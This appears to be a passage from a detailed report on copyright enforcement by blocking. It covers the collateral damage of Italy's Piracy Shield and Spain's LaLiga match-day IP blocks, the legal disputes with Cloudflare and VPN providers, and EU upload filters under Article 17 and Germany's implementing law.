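In early February 2024, providers blocked an IP address belonging to Hetzner, a large German hosting company. A Portuguese hosting firm later rented it for its own customers, and in May 2024 the address carried part of the DNS service for 325 domain names, over half of which also used it for mail and websites. The firm noticed that emails to and from Italian customers were failing. It asked Hetzner for another address and received one, and the problem ended after 16 days. The firm learned that Piracy Shield was the cause only when the researchers contacted it.

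The firm was lucky that customers in Italy emailed it and that its staff could trace the fault to an IP address. It solved its own problem by giving up the address, but the blocklist entry remained. Providers were still blocking the address in June 2025, so the next Hetzner customer to receive it would have the same problem.

The list contained 15 addresses belonging to three companies that protect websites from denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a site with traffic. A site under attack moves its traffic to such a company within minutes, and if it is given a blocked address, visitors in Italy can't reach it. The list also contained 94 addresses associated with Akamai, one of the largest content delivery networks, although AGCOM instructs rights holders in its guidance not to report such networks.

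### What the study could not count

Sommese and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, and the true number is probably higher. OpenINTEL doesn't cover every country's domain names. They checked for damage by opening websites, so they would miss a blocked mail server, a blocked database or an app that couldn't reach its server. Their estimate of leased addresses is also conservative.

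The study leaves out the most widely reported errors. It assumes that every name a rights holder reported was a pirate site, so a misclassification like the Google Drive ticket cannot appear in its results. Its historical count includes only blocks still in force in June 2025, because Infotech gives no dates for blocks that ended. The count therefore omits the 40,000 sites behind the Cloudflare address, which alone would exceed its total of 7,742.

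The researchers also took their measurements from outside Italy, because Italian law forbids access to blocked content. They used the list and DNS records to infer what should be unreachable, but did not test this on Italian connections. If some providers were slow or careless in applying the list, fewer people lost access than the figures imply. The Portuguese firm's experience suggests that the blocks matched the list, but it is a single case.

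Nobody has estimated the financial damage. A hotel in Spain whose website can't be reached from Italy loses some bookings, while an Indonesian company may lose nothing, but the study counts them equally.

### Five days to object

The October 2024 amendment added a way to get an entry removed. According to Italy's answers to the European Commission, anyone with a qualified interest can file a complaint within five days of the block or the order, and AGCOM's board then has ten days to decide. An owner who misses the five-day deadline can't use the procedure. Sommese and colleagues write that owners can ask AGCOM to lift the block "within a maximum of five days", which could be read as a deadline for AGCOM, but the official answers are the better source because AGCOM itself applies the rule.

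If a ticket is filed on a Sunday evening, the owner of a blocked site has until the following Friday to notice the block and complain. AGCOM notifies the site's operator of an urgent order if it can identify the operator, but the file does not name the owners of other sites at the same address. The providers' warning page mentions the right to complain, but customers see it only after a DNS block, and bystanders are affected by address blocks. The owner of a French hotel's website would have to learn from an Italian guest that the page does not load, rule out a fault, suspect a football blocklist and enter the address on AGCOM's site, all within the working week.

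Later users of a blocked address cannot meet the complaint deadline. The Portuguese firm's mail failed in May 2024, about three months after the block. Even if the complaint procedure had existed then, the deadline would have long passed.

Italy told the Commission that AGCOM's search page satisfies the principle of transparency. People can use the page to check an address they suspect is blocked, but a hosting company looking for unexpected blocks would have to type in its addresses one at a time. If AGCOM published the list, hosting companies could compare it with their own addresses automatically, warn customers and remove the pirates. The study recommends publishing the list and notifying owners immediately. Keeping the list secret does little for enforcement. AGCOM could reasonably fear that pirates would use a published list to see which addresses to abandon, but they can already learn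 that by testing their own streams.

An owner can still sue in the regional administrative court of Lazio, which reviews all AGCOM decisions. But suing makes little sense for a car mechanic when asking the hosting company for a new address is quicker and cheaper. This helps explain why so few wrong entries leave the list. Nemeroff and Terrell's claim that there is no effective redress at all is too strong as a description of the rules but close to the truth for most of the people affected.

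### The case for the system

AGCOM and the leagues argue that a remedy that takes a week is useless for live sport, because a match loses most of its value at the final whistle, whereas a film is still worth money the day after someone uploads it illegally. In its defence, Italy cites a 2023 European Commission recommendation that member states make prompt orders possible for live events, including against intermediaries who are not liable for the piracy. The Lazio court also supported the regulator in 2024, when it rejected a challenge from an association of providers.

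AGCOM measures success by the number of blocks. By January 2026 the platform had disabled more than 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 IP addresses (Neowin, *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance*). By October the totals were over 121,000 domain names and 20,000 IP addresses (Zazoom, *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia*, 2026). The authorities also fined 3,359 people for watching pirated material between February 2024 and August 2026 (Zazoom, *Pirateria audiovisiva in due anni oscurati 139mila siti e multati 3.359 utenti*, 2026).

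These numbers measure blocking activity and are hard to treat as evidence of less piracy. Rights holders added names more than twice as fast in 2026 as in the two years before. Part of the increase may come from the wider range of programmes the platform now covers, but an increase would also occur if pirates replaced each blocked name with a new one. Sommese and colleagues followed 6,630 blocked names for which they had records, and 61% later pointed to at least one address that was not on the list. About half of the blocked addresses no longer responded in June 2025, which suggests that the pirates had moved elsewhere.

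A better test would be whether fewer people watch pirate streams or more people pay. Sommese and colleagues cite claims that the system has failed to turn pirates into subscribers, and a Dutch study that found no drop in the share of the population using The Pirate Bay after a court ordered it blocked. Neither settles the matter for Italy. People can return to a download site all week, but a football fan who loses the stream twice in the first half might give up, and the leagues' argument depends on such interruptions. Without viewing figures, AGCOM cannot show that this happens often enough to matter. Vitale reports that AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi challenged the official figures in June 2026. She had earlier called for the platform's suspension after the major overblocking incidents.

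Italian companies can also pursue pirates by suing hosting firms in the European Union or asking the police there for help. Nearly 77% of the blocked addresses were in the EU, 38% of them in the Netherlands alone, and one company hosted almost a tenth of the total. Legal action takes months, so it can't replace a quick block on match day, but it could reduce the number of blocks that rights holders need.

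### Questions from Brussels

Italy had to notify the European Commission of its planned changes to the rules in 2025. The Commission asked, among other things, how AGCOM verifies the evidence that rights holders submit. Italy replied by describing the software's checks and said that AGCOM considers whether a block is proportionate only if someone complains. Because complaints are due within five days and the blocklist is secret, most blocks are never assessed for proportionality.

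On 13 June 2025 the European Commission sent Italy a letter of comments. Nemeroff and Terrell write that the letter criticised the lack of oversight, though they had an interest in the outcome because Cloudflare and an industry association had complained to the Commission. Sommese and colleagues report that the Commission warned that blocking shared addresses without a judge's involvement could harm lawful services. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, authorities can order action against illegal content, but the orders must meet certain conditions. Italy replied that its orders state their legal basis and reasons, apply only in Italy and can be appealed.

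The comments did not stop the system, and the Commission does not object to fast blocking as such. In July 2026, Rossi (2026) reported in *Pirateria online, l’UE valuta la stretta sugli hosting* that the Commission was studying new anti-piracy measures aimed at hosting companies, with options including blacklists and rapid removal.

### The fine on Cloudflare

AGCOM's dispute with Cloudflare began with a gap in enforcement. AGCOM estimates that about 70% of the targeted pirate sites use Cloudflare's services, according to Holguin's *Italy fines Cloudflare €14M for non compliance with anti piracy order*. Internet providers that blocked these sites by IP address would repeat the mistake of February 2024, whereas Cloudflare can refuse to deliver a single site, as it did in France. AGCOM has a strong argument on this point, because an order to Cloudflare could do less collateral damage than an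 order to providers.

On 18 February 2025 AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to stop resolving the domain names and routing traffic to the addresses that rights holders had reported, or to make the pirated content unavailable by other means. Microsoft received a similar order for its search engine, Bing, and removed the listed names from its results. Cloudflare did not reply, refused to register for the platform, and challenged the order in court. It argued that filtering at its resolver, 1.1.1.1, could disrupt the service for users worldwide. AGCOM answered that Cloudflare could technically block specific names without harming the resolver.

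In December 2024 the Court of Milan had already ordered Cloudflare to block pirate services showing Serie A matches, across its delivery network, resolver and other services, as TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Must Block ‘Piracy Shield’ Domains and IP Addresses Across its Service* reports. Cloudflare objects to AGCOM's order on the grounds that private firms supply the entries and nobody reviews them first.

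On 23 December 2025 the Lazio court ordered AGCOM to give Cloudflare the records behind the blocking orders. Six days later AGCOM's board approved the €14,247,698.56 fine, with only Giomi voting against. It notified Cloudflare on 8 January 2026. Cloudflare had still not received the records in March. According to Nemeroff and Terrell, AGCOM had offered to let the company inspect some of them under supervision at its Naples office. The timing looks bad, though the proceedings against Cloudflare had been under way for months.

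The law caps such fines at 2% of turnover. AGCOM used Cloudflare's worldwide turnover, and the fine is about 1% of that. Cloudflare says only its Italian revenue counts, which would limit the fine to about €140,000 and implies that it earns around €7 million a year in Italy. Which figure is used also matters for foreign resolvers and VPN services with few paying customers in Italy, which could ignore a fine based on Italian revenue but not one based on global turnover.

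### The Lazio ruling

The Lazio court dismissed Cloudflare's appeals in judgment no. 13201/2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* dates the ruling to 17 July 2026, while Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* gives 24 June. The judges may have decided the case in June and published the judgment in July.

Cloudflare had raised five objections to the original order, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*. It argued that it fell under the Portuguese regulator because its European legal seat is in Portugal, and that AGCOM had no power to bind companies established abroad. It also complained that AGCOM had given it no notice or hearing before the order, had not checked whether the rights holders' reports were reliable, and had ignored freedom of expression, the right to information and the freedom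 to do business. It raised 11 more objections to the fine, including to how AGCOM had calculated it.

The court rejected every claim, some as inadmissible or late and others as unfounded. According to Cundò (2026), in *Piracy Shield, il TAR Lazio conferma la legittimità del sistema*, AGCOM commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio and Serie B, the second football league, welcomed the judgment as confirmation that Piracy Shield is lawful. The judgment supports the regulator's power to give orders to foreign companies, but it settles less about wrongly blocked sites, because the company before the court had refused to block anything. A hotel or hosting firm that lost its Italian customers for 320 days would raise a different question, close to the one Kharitonov put to the European Court of Human Rights. Italy, unlike Russia, is still bound by that court's rulings.

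Cloudflare announced that it would appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. Until the Council rules, the judgment stands and Cloudflare owes the fine. The order behind the fine covers thousands of domain names and IP addresses, and Cloudflare had been trying to see the evidence for them.

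## Spain's blocking of IP addresses during football matches

Spain's blocks usually last a few hours, but they affect far more websites than Italy's permanent ones. On match days, the main internet providers block IP addresses sent to them by LaLiga, the top men's football league, and they lift most of the blocks soon after the matches end. Some of these addresses are shared by more websites than almost any others on the internet. The measurement project OONI recorded many hours in which blocks on 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domain names.

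### The judgment of December 2024

LaLiga and Telefónica Audiovisual Digital, which owns the broadcaster Movistar Plus+, brought the case to Commercial Court No. 6 in Barcelona. Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2025), a written answer to a member of parliament, lists the six companies bound by the judgment of 18 December 2024: Vodafone España, Vodafone ONO, Orange Espagne, Digi, Telefónica España and Telefónica Móviles. The last two belong to the same group as Telefónica Audiovisual Digital.

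The providers formally accepted the claim, and the judge recorded that their acceptance did not harm third parties, according to Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad*, a critical blog post by a developer who lives in Spain. Nobody appealed, so the judgment became final. Every party either wanted the blocks or had agreed to them, so none had much reason to ask what else used the addresses.

The judgment lists 123 IP addresses and lets the claimants add "successor" addresses at their own discretion. According to Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2025) of 2 October, LaLiga and Movistar have to give the providers the current list, and its *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2026) of 24 February adds that they contact the providers directly. An earlier order, announced by Telefónica (2022), already let the company add web addresses, domains and IP addresses every week without telling the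 court first.

In March 2025 LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, reportedly said that around 3,000 addresses were blocked every weekend. That is about 24 times as many as the judgment lists. Coinerella notes that an independent measurement on Digi's network found nearly 800 during one match.

TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Asks Court to End LaLiga’s “Illegal” Blocking Response* reports that the claimants' case focused on Encrypted Client Hello, a newer feature of secure connections that hides the site name normally visible in the SNI field. Without the name, an internet provider can't single out a pirate site on a shared server and can identify it only by IP address.

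The government says that court supervision fully guarantees public control of the process. A judge approved the scheme and its first 123 addresses, but the government does not mention anyone in its answers who checks the addresses LaLiga adds each weekend. Italy's platform at least compares new entries with a whitelist.

The EU's net neutrality rules have not stopped the blocks in Spain either. The Austrian commission used these rules to forbid IP blocks, but the providers there had no court judgment to rely on. The rules let providers manage traffic to comply with a judgment, as the Spanish government pointed out in February 2026.

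### How OONI detected the blocks

OONI relies on volunteers whose app tries to open a set list of websites and records what happens. For its June 2026 study, it compared the tests that volunteers in Spain had run since 1 January with tests from a computer in Frankfurt. To exclude servers that were down, it considered only addresses that had been tested more than five times from Frankfurt, with under 1% of those tests failing. It counted an address as blocked on a Spanish network if volunteers there had tested it at least twice within an hour and more than 90% of the attempts had failed, so an address with ten tests or fewer counted only if every one failed.

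To find out which sites used the blocked addresses, the researchers compiled 9.2 million domain names from popularity rankings, lists of sites that censors often target, and public logs of security certificates. From 4 May 2026, they looked up every name four times a day from inside and outside Spain. For each block, they used the lookup closest in time.

The researchers called a domain fully blocked if all the addresses it pointed to were in the blocked set, and partially blocked if only some were. If one of a shop's two addresses was in the set, some customers might still reach it through the other. But the researchers often had no tests of the other address, so some partially blocked domains may have been completely unreachable.

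### Half a million domains

Between January and June, blocks affected 554,507 of the 9.2 million domains at least once, or about 6% (the study gives 5.8%). The 7,441 blocked addresses belonged to 36 networks. The table gives OONI's counts for five of these networks, with the average number of domains per address.

| Network | Affected domains | Blocked addresses | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
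| Cloudflare | 501,305 | 2,218 | 226 |
| Squarespace | 18,592 | 1 | 18,592 |
| Cloudflare London | 18,021 | 2 | 9,011 |
| Amazon | 11,647 | 4,286 | 2.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 972 | 12 | 81 |

Cloudflare's main network held 90% of the affected domains. Cloudflare and Squarespace, a company that builds and hosts websites, put huge numbers of customers behind a few shared addresses. Amazon mostly rents out servers with their own addresses, so blocking one address does much less damage.

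Telefónica applied the blocks most consistently. OONI counted 144 hours in which more than 400,000 domains were blocked on Telefónica's network, with a peak of 478,052. Orange had 103 such hours. Vodafone España blocked less regularly but reached the same scale with only two to six IP addresses detected as blocked at a time. Mas Orange, a separate network, blocked little until late March and then caught up.

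In its peak hour, Telefónica alone blocked 86% of all the domains that any provider blocked over five months, so largely the same sites go down match after match. If Telefónica blocked at least 400,000 of the 554,507 domains in each of its 144 hours, the average domain was blocked in at least about 104 of them.

The blocks affected sites including Amnesty International in Ireland and Australia, the Australian Senate, a court in Bergamo, several national UNICEF sites, the book site Goodreads and the messaging service WeChat. They also affected some Amazon storage addresses that other companies' apps use to fetch files, so a list of websites understates the harm, as it did with the Russian dental scanners.

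### What the count misses and what it overstates

Tebas spoke of 3,000 addresses a weekend, but OONI usually detected only a handful in any hour outside Digi's network. OONI can detect a block only if one of the websites its volunteers test happens to use the address. Addresses shared by many websites are tested often, while a blocked Amazon server with one customer will probably go unnoticed. Coverage also depends on when volunteers run the app, so if OONI detected no blocks in a given hour, it may be because nobody ran a test.

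Other features of the study push the number up. The 554,507 domains include the pirate sites that LaLiga meant to block, and OONI does not say how many there are. Stan (2026), in *Spain's LALIGA blocks knocked out 500,000+ websites*, called all the domains "innocent", which the evidence does not support. A domain in a certificate log may not have a working website, and many of those that do probably have few visitors in Spain. For the four months before the lookups began, the researchers assumed that each domain had the same addresses as in early May, so sites that moved may be wrongly included or left out.

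The Twente researchers confirmed their 510 unrelated websites by hand, so the two totals don't measure the same thing. Still, removing every pirate site and dead domain from the Spanish list would probably leave hundreds of thousands of names. Cloudflare paid for part of OONI's research, but OONI worked independently and published its data.

### False certificates on Digi's network

Most providers drop the traffic to a blocked address. On Digi Mobil's network, OONI found that equipment answered in the website's place. The customer's browser received a security certificate that the equipment had signed itself, rather than the site's own, in the name of an organisation called "Widgits Pty Ltd". If the customer clicks past the browser's security warning, the equipment can read everything the customer and the site exchange, including passwords, which is why security researchers call this a man-in-the-middle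 attack.

The study contains no evidence that Digi read anyone's traffic. Digi was probably trying to show a notice, since Coinerella describes a Digi page that tells customers the address is blocked under the Barcelona judgment and links to a LaLiga press release. A provider can show such a page on a secure connection only by impersonating the site. Movistar's customers get no explanation, and their connection just hangs. Digi's method is more informative, but it also trains people to ignore security warnings, the same problem Aaron described with DNS warning pages.

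One false certificate is enough to prove interception, so checking for false certificates detected far more blocked addresses than checking for failed connections. It found 7,334 of the 7,441 addresses, but these hosted only 10,759 domains. By these figures, the other 107 addresses hosted about 98% of the affected domains. LaLiga could therefore have avoided nearly all the measured damage by leaving those 107 addresses off the list, though some pirate streams would have stayed online.

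### Blocks that outlast the match

OONI checked the timing by tracking one IP address that volunteers had tested during all the matches. On seven networks, the block began shortly before kick-off and ended soon after the match. Because the blocks are temporary, Spain avoids most of the leftover blocklist entries that accumulate in Italy.

Disruption has also been reported outside matches. Del Valle (2026), in *Movistar’s anti-piracy measures blocking legit streams*, reported that Movistar customers had trouble reaching lawful services in March when no LaLiga match was on. In October, Bustos (2026), in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*, described Olivier Maras, a consultant in Pego who had been without access to his company for 115 hours. If those hours were continuous, the block lasted through several nights with no football.

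Blocking now also covers more of the week. In March 2026 a second ruling, for Telefónica's broadcaster, extended the system to the Champions League, tennis and golf, according to Coinerella. El Output's *The courts allow Movistar Plus+ to cut off live pirate sports broadcasts* reports that providers must cut off the streams within 30 minutes.

### LaLiga's case against Cloudflare

LaLiga estimates that piracy costs Spanish clubs €600 million to €700 million a year. It blames infrastructure companies for the collateral damage, because pirates hide among their lawful customers. Wolters Kluwer's *Fighting online piracy in 2025* recounts that Tebas has called Cloudflare an accomplice to piracy. By his figures, 35–45% of the blocked addresses belong to Cloudflare.

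Part of this argument is sound, since Cloudflare can refuse to deliver a single pirate site, as it did in France. A 2023 discussion paper from the EU's intellectual property office also accepts that IP blocking may be the only practical option against uncooperative hosting companies. But the paper recommends excluding addresses known for shared hosting and limiting blocks to the duration of the event. The Spanish system mostly limits blocks to match times but does not exclude shared hosting addresses.

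LaLiga also has some evidence that the blocks work. It compared a Champions League semi-final between Barcelona and Inter with a match between Barcelona and Real Madrid four days later. The second match had a much larger legal audience, and TorrentFreak quotes LaLiga's claim that piracy was 60% lower during it. Viewing figures are better evidence than AGCOM's count of blocked domains, but these come from LaLiga itself and from two matches in different competitions. More legal viewers would also be expected when Spain's two biggest clubs meet.

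### Replies from Cloudflare, Vercel and businesses

Cloudflare calls the blocks censorship that stops people from reaching lawful sites during matches. TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain* quotes its policy chief, Alissa Starzak, as saying that blocking shared addresses is "highly likely to have collateral effects". Both sides have also taken the dispute to the United States Trade Representative. Cloudflare calls such blocking a trade barrier, while LaLiga calls Cloudflare the main facilitator of illegal broadcasts worldwide.

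Vercel, which hosts websites for software developers, objects that LaLiga had internet providers block whole IP addresses when only particular domains were infringing. It wants LaLiga to ask for the infringing content to be removed instead. Coinerella cites a theory from the Spanish broadband forum bandaancha that LaLiga blocks the addresses of companies that are slow to answer its notices. If so, the blocks pressure hosting companies by harming their customers. Other companies say they received no notice, so the theory doesn't explain every case.

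The website of Madrid Salud, the city's public health authority, was unreachable during football matches on 14 December 2025. A month earlier, the blocks reportedly affected hospital websites and pedidosis.app, a tool that emergency departments use to calculate children's doses of medicine. In ADSLZone's *Javier Sanz y el problema de los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026), the site's founder calls it "brutal" to run a lawful business and have it blocked on a Saturday. A company in the Canary Islands moved its systems to Amazon to avoid the blocks. This may work, since Amazon's customers share addresses less, but Amazon had more blocked addresses than any other company in the study.

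### Failed challenges in court

Cloudflare and RootedCON, the association behind a large Spanish security conference, were not parties to the original case and could not appeal, so they asked the Barcelona court to annul its judgment. The court refused on 25 March 2025, less than two months after the blocks began.

LALIGA's *Commercial Court No. 6 of Barcelona upholds the judgment* (2025) quotes the court as finding no proof of damage and noting that the applicants had neither identified nor quantified any, nor asked to present evidence of it. The government's account, however, mentions several reports on harmful effects that came with the applications. The judge evidently did not accept these as proof of concrete damage. OONI's measurements might have supplied some of the missing evidence, but they came more than a year later.

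RootedCON appealed to the Constitutional Court in May 2025, and Pastor (2025), in *Los bloqueos de IP de LaLiga amenazan la próxima temporada*, reported that Cloudflare did the same in June. Cloudflare alleges that the claimants did not tell the Barcelona judge that thousands of websites shared the addresses. As of April 2026 the Constitutional Court had not resolved either appeal. If it rejects them, the applicants could still try the European Court of Human Rights, where Kharitonov won.

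### The orders against VPN providers

In February 2026 a commercial court in Córdoba ordered NordVPN and Proton VPN to stop users in Spain from reaching 16 websites that streamed LaLiga matches. ThaiCERT's *Spanish Court Orders NordVPN and ProtonVPN to Block LaLiga Piracy Websites* (2026) notes that the judge issued the orders without hearing the companies and that they cannot be appealed. Both companies said they learned of the proceedings from the public announcement. The court treated VPN providers as intermediaries under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to the sports law site IUSPORT, the orders refer to the Barcelona judgment and describe VPNs as a way around it.

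The orders name 16 websites but require the companies to block the sites' IP addresses, so VPN users, like other internet users, could lose access to unrelated sites on the same servers. LaLiga later asked the court to fine NordVPN for not complying. On 19 May the judge refused because there was a genuine technical dispute and the lists of addresses changed too fast to implement, but the order still stands.

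### Parliament and the 2026/27 season

The government has treated the blocks as a matter for the courts. In October 2025 it wrote that the culture ministry had received no formal complaints and had no data on wrongly blocked sites. By February 2026, the digital ministry had acknowledged "collateral effects" in an answer to deputies from the left-wing party Izquierda Unida, and said it was talking to businesses and users about them.

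On 29 April 2026 the economy committee of the lower house approved a non-binding motion from the Catalan party ERC, after the governing Socialists amended it. The motion, published in Congreso de los Diputados' *Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales* (2026), asks the government to monitor the effects of blocking orders on lawful services and to study a reform that would require proportionality and consideration for third parties. It mentions Transporta'm, an app affected by a block. Coinerella doubts that such a rule would have changed the Barcelona judgment, since the judge had already assumed that third parties would not be harmed. A duty to check that assumption before each block would protect them better than the principle alone.

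Camiña's *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (2026) reported in September that the blocks had resumed with the new season. In October LaLiga asked the EU to add four VPN services to its piracy list, according to Qué!'s *LaLiga pide a la UE meter a las VPN en la lista* (2026). In early December ADSLZone's *La piratería no entiende de fronteras y nuestra respuesta tampoco* (2026) reported LaLiga's announcement that it had blocked another 2,715 domains, and noted that the IP blocks in Spain were still affecting unrelated sites. Days later, El Folio's *Proton denuncia 217.000 entradas de LaLiga, incluido su logo* (2026) reported that Proton alleged its logo appeared in 217,081 blocking records, which LaLiga denies. The authorisation should expire when LaLiga's current broadcasting deal ends, which Coinerella expects on 20 June 2027.

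### What an affected owner can do

Spain has no equivalent of AGCOM's complaint procedure, which is itself inadequate. Nobody has to notify the owners of other sites that share a blocked IP address, and those owners have no regulator to ask to lift the block. Most blocks end within hours, before any court could act, and resume for the next match.

The government tells affected owners to go to court to claim damages or argue that the blocks violate their rights. *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se lavan las manos* (Bustos, September 2026) accuses the government and the judiciary of refusing to take responsibility for the harm to third parties. RootedCON and another group, HackBCN, offer businesses expert help and a template claim. By May 2026 businesses had reported about €2 million in losses on a platform that collects such reports, but LaLiga says no formal claim for damages has reached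 the courts.

Site owners have little reason to bring the first claim. To prove a loss, they would need records showing where, when and on which provider's network the connection failed, and during which match, as well as an estimate of the sales they missed. For a shop that loses a few Saturday afternoons of sales, the expert evidence could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

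## Copyright upload filters in the European Union

An upload filter checks each file separately, so it avoids the collateral damage of IP blocking. A wrong match affects one video, and the platform knows who uploaded it and can notify them. Errors occur because software can recognise a copy of a song or film but cannot determine whether the copy is legal, and because copyright owners sometimes supply the wrong material for comparison.

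### Liability for what users upload

Under older EU rules, a platform that stored its users' files was usually not liable for an illegal one until it knew about it. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive changed this for commercial services, such as YouTube, that give the public access to large amounts of protected material uploaded by users. The law treats these services as publishing the material themselves, so they need a licence from the rights holders, who are free to refuse.

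A platform without a licence is liable for infringing uploads unless it can show that it:

- made best efforts to get a licence
- made best efforts, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep out specific works that rights holders had given it the necessary information about
- removed works quickly after a well-founded notice, and made best efforts to stop anyone from uploading them again

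The best efforts required of a platform depend on its size and audience, the type of material, and the cost of suitable tools. A service less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million only has to seek licences and act on notices. Once it passes 5 million visitors a month, it must also try to keep removed works from being uploaded again.

Article 17 also protects users. Cooperation between platforms and rights holders must not block lawful uploads, and users in every member state can rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. The article must not lead to a general duty to monitor.

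The text doesn't mention filters or any other technology. But a platform that has to keep a particular song off its service can't know which uploads contain the song without checking them, and a large platform can't check them by hand. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted this in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). It found that platforms in effect have to review uploads before publication, and that large ones need automatic tools to do so. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative.

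Article 17 makes platforms liable for infringing uploads they let through, but it sets no comparable penalty for blocking lawful ones. A platform that is unsure whether an upload is lawful therefore has the same reason to block too much as the Austrian internet providers had.

### From a reference file to a claim

YouTube launched its matching system, Content ID, in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over pirated clips. According to *We learn through mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023), YouTube had spent more than $100 million on the system by 2018. Content ID predates Article 17, but after 2019 a large platform without a similar system would struggle to show that it met high industry standards.

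A rights holder uploads a reference file, such as a song or an episode of a series, and states in which countries it owns the rights. YouTube's software reduces the file to a fingerprint, a compact description of its sound or picture that remains recognisable after compression or small edits. It also fingerprints every new upload and looks for matching passages. For music, it can also compare melodies to recognise cover versions. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the video and applies the rule the rights holder has chosen. The rule can block the video, give the rights holder the video's advertising revenue, or only track how many people watch it.

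The reference files serve as the blocklist, and the upload server enforces it. As in Italy and Spain, private companies add the entries. YouTube limits Content ID access to companies with large catalogues. In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access and 4,454 used it, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Active rights holders averaged about 560,000 claims each.

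On YouTube, rights holders chose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90% of claims, so a wrong claim usually leaves the video online and sends the money it earns to someone with no right to it. Grosse Ruse-Khan, in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, points out that the debate about upload filters has mostly concerned blocking.

### Parodies, quotations and bad reference files

A match shows that an upload contains part of a particular recording. It doesn't show whether the uploader has a licence, whether the copyright has expired, or whether the use is a quotation. If a film critic plays 20 seconds of a scene while explaining why it fails, and a fan posts the same 20 seconds because he likes it, the software finds the same match in both videos. Better matching would not tell these two uses apart, because the legal difference lies in the critic's commentary and purpose.

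The reference file can also be wrong. If a television channel registers a news programme that includes public-domain footage of a rocket launch, every other video with that footage will match, including the space agency's own. If a record label registers a song built on a drum loop that thousands of musicians have licensed, the other musicians' songs will match too. The software has matched correctly in both cases, but the channel and the label have claimed material that isn't theirs. A successful dispute clears only one video, and the reference file keeps producing claims until the rights holder or YouTube corrects it.

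In its first report on copyright claims, YouTube (2021) acknowledged that flawed ownership data causes conflicts between rights holders, and that without a lot of work from the companies that use Content ID, "lawful expression could be inappropriately impacted". This is a fair argument for limiting access to Content ID. It also means that Content ID's accuracy depends on how carefully a few thousand companies maintain their files, even though they can make money from wrong claims.

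### Poland's challenge

Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul Article 17 in May 2019, five weeks after the directive was adopted. It argued that platforms could escape liability only by checking every upload before publication, that this required software, and that the software would block lawful uploads along with illegal ones. Poland also argued that the article gave platforms "carte blanche" in designing the filters. It said a complaint procedure would not solve the problem, because a lawful post about current events could lose its interest by the time the platform restored it.

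The Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 17 restricts freedom of expression and that the restriction follows directly from the law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had argued that Article 17 did not limit free expression and that they were not responsible for any limit.

In April 2022 the EU Court of Justice upheld Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, finding that its restriction on freedom of expression came with enough safeguards. Poland had proposed that platforms should only have to seek licences and remove works after a notice. The judges agreed that this would restrict expression less, but thought it would protect copyright less effectively. They also relied on the article's wording, which requires platforms to make "best efforts" to keep protected works out, but to ensure that lawful uploads are not blocked. The judges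 repeated an earlier ruling that a filter violates freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content.

Spain and France argued that a platform could block everything that matched and restore lawful uploads after a complaint. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe rejected this in his advisory opinion to the court. He expected many users not to complain because they would not know enough about copyright to tell whether their uploads were lawful. Much of what people share online is also out of date within days, he noted, so even a temporary block can do permanent damage. He, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission all held that the filter itself has to let lawful uses through. The court agreed that the directive rules out measures that block lawful content at upload.

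The Advocate General would allow automatic blocking only of "manifestly" infringing uploads. The court did not use that word, but held that platforms can't be required to block content if they would need to make an "independent assessment" to decide whether it is illegal. Copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais wrote in *Article 17 survives, but freedom of expression safeguards are key*, published on Kluwer Copyright Blog on the day of the judgment, that the judges had avoided concrete guidance but probably shared the Advocate General's view. The two tests should give similar results in practice. A platform can block a complete copy of a film without an independent assessment, but a remix or a review with clips needs one and should stay online until someone sends a notice.

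The European Commission's 2021 guidance had given users less protection. It also used the "manifestly infringing" test, but let rights holders earmark works that would lose a lot of value if they leaked. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a platform that ignored an earmark could be liable even if the upload was not manifestly infringing. Quintais thinks the judgment probably rules this out.

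The court examined the directive and expressly left open whether any national law or platform's filter complies with it. Poland had called the protection for lawful uses wishful thinking because the software cannot recognise them. The judgment implies that filters must let doubtful matches through, but the court did not specify how a program should identify them.

### Germany's 15 seconds

Germany's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz*, in force since August 2021, presumes that certain uses of protected works are allowed and requires platforms to publish those uploads even if they match a protected work. To qualify, an upload must contain less than half of the protected work (images may appear whole) and combine it with other material. In addition, either the amount used must be small or the user must have marked the use as lawful.

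For non-commercial uploads, these amounts count as small:

| Type of work | Limit |
|---|---|
| Film or video | 15 seconds |
| Music or other sound | 15 seconds |
| Text | 160 characters |
| Photo or graphic | 125 kilobytes |

*Update Urheberrecht* (Brelle, 2021), a set of slides on the new law, gives the law's limit for text as 165 characters, but the correct figure is 160.

A holiday video that includes 12 seconds of a three-minute song passes the filter. The same 12 seconds posted alone do not, because the uploader has added nothing. A video that includes 12 seconds of a 20-second advertising jingle also fails, because it uses more than half of the jingle. A critic who quotes 40 seconds of a film has to mark the quotation as lawful for the platform to publish it.

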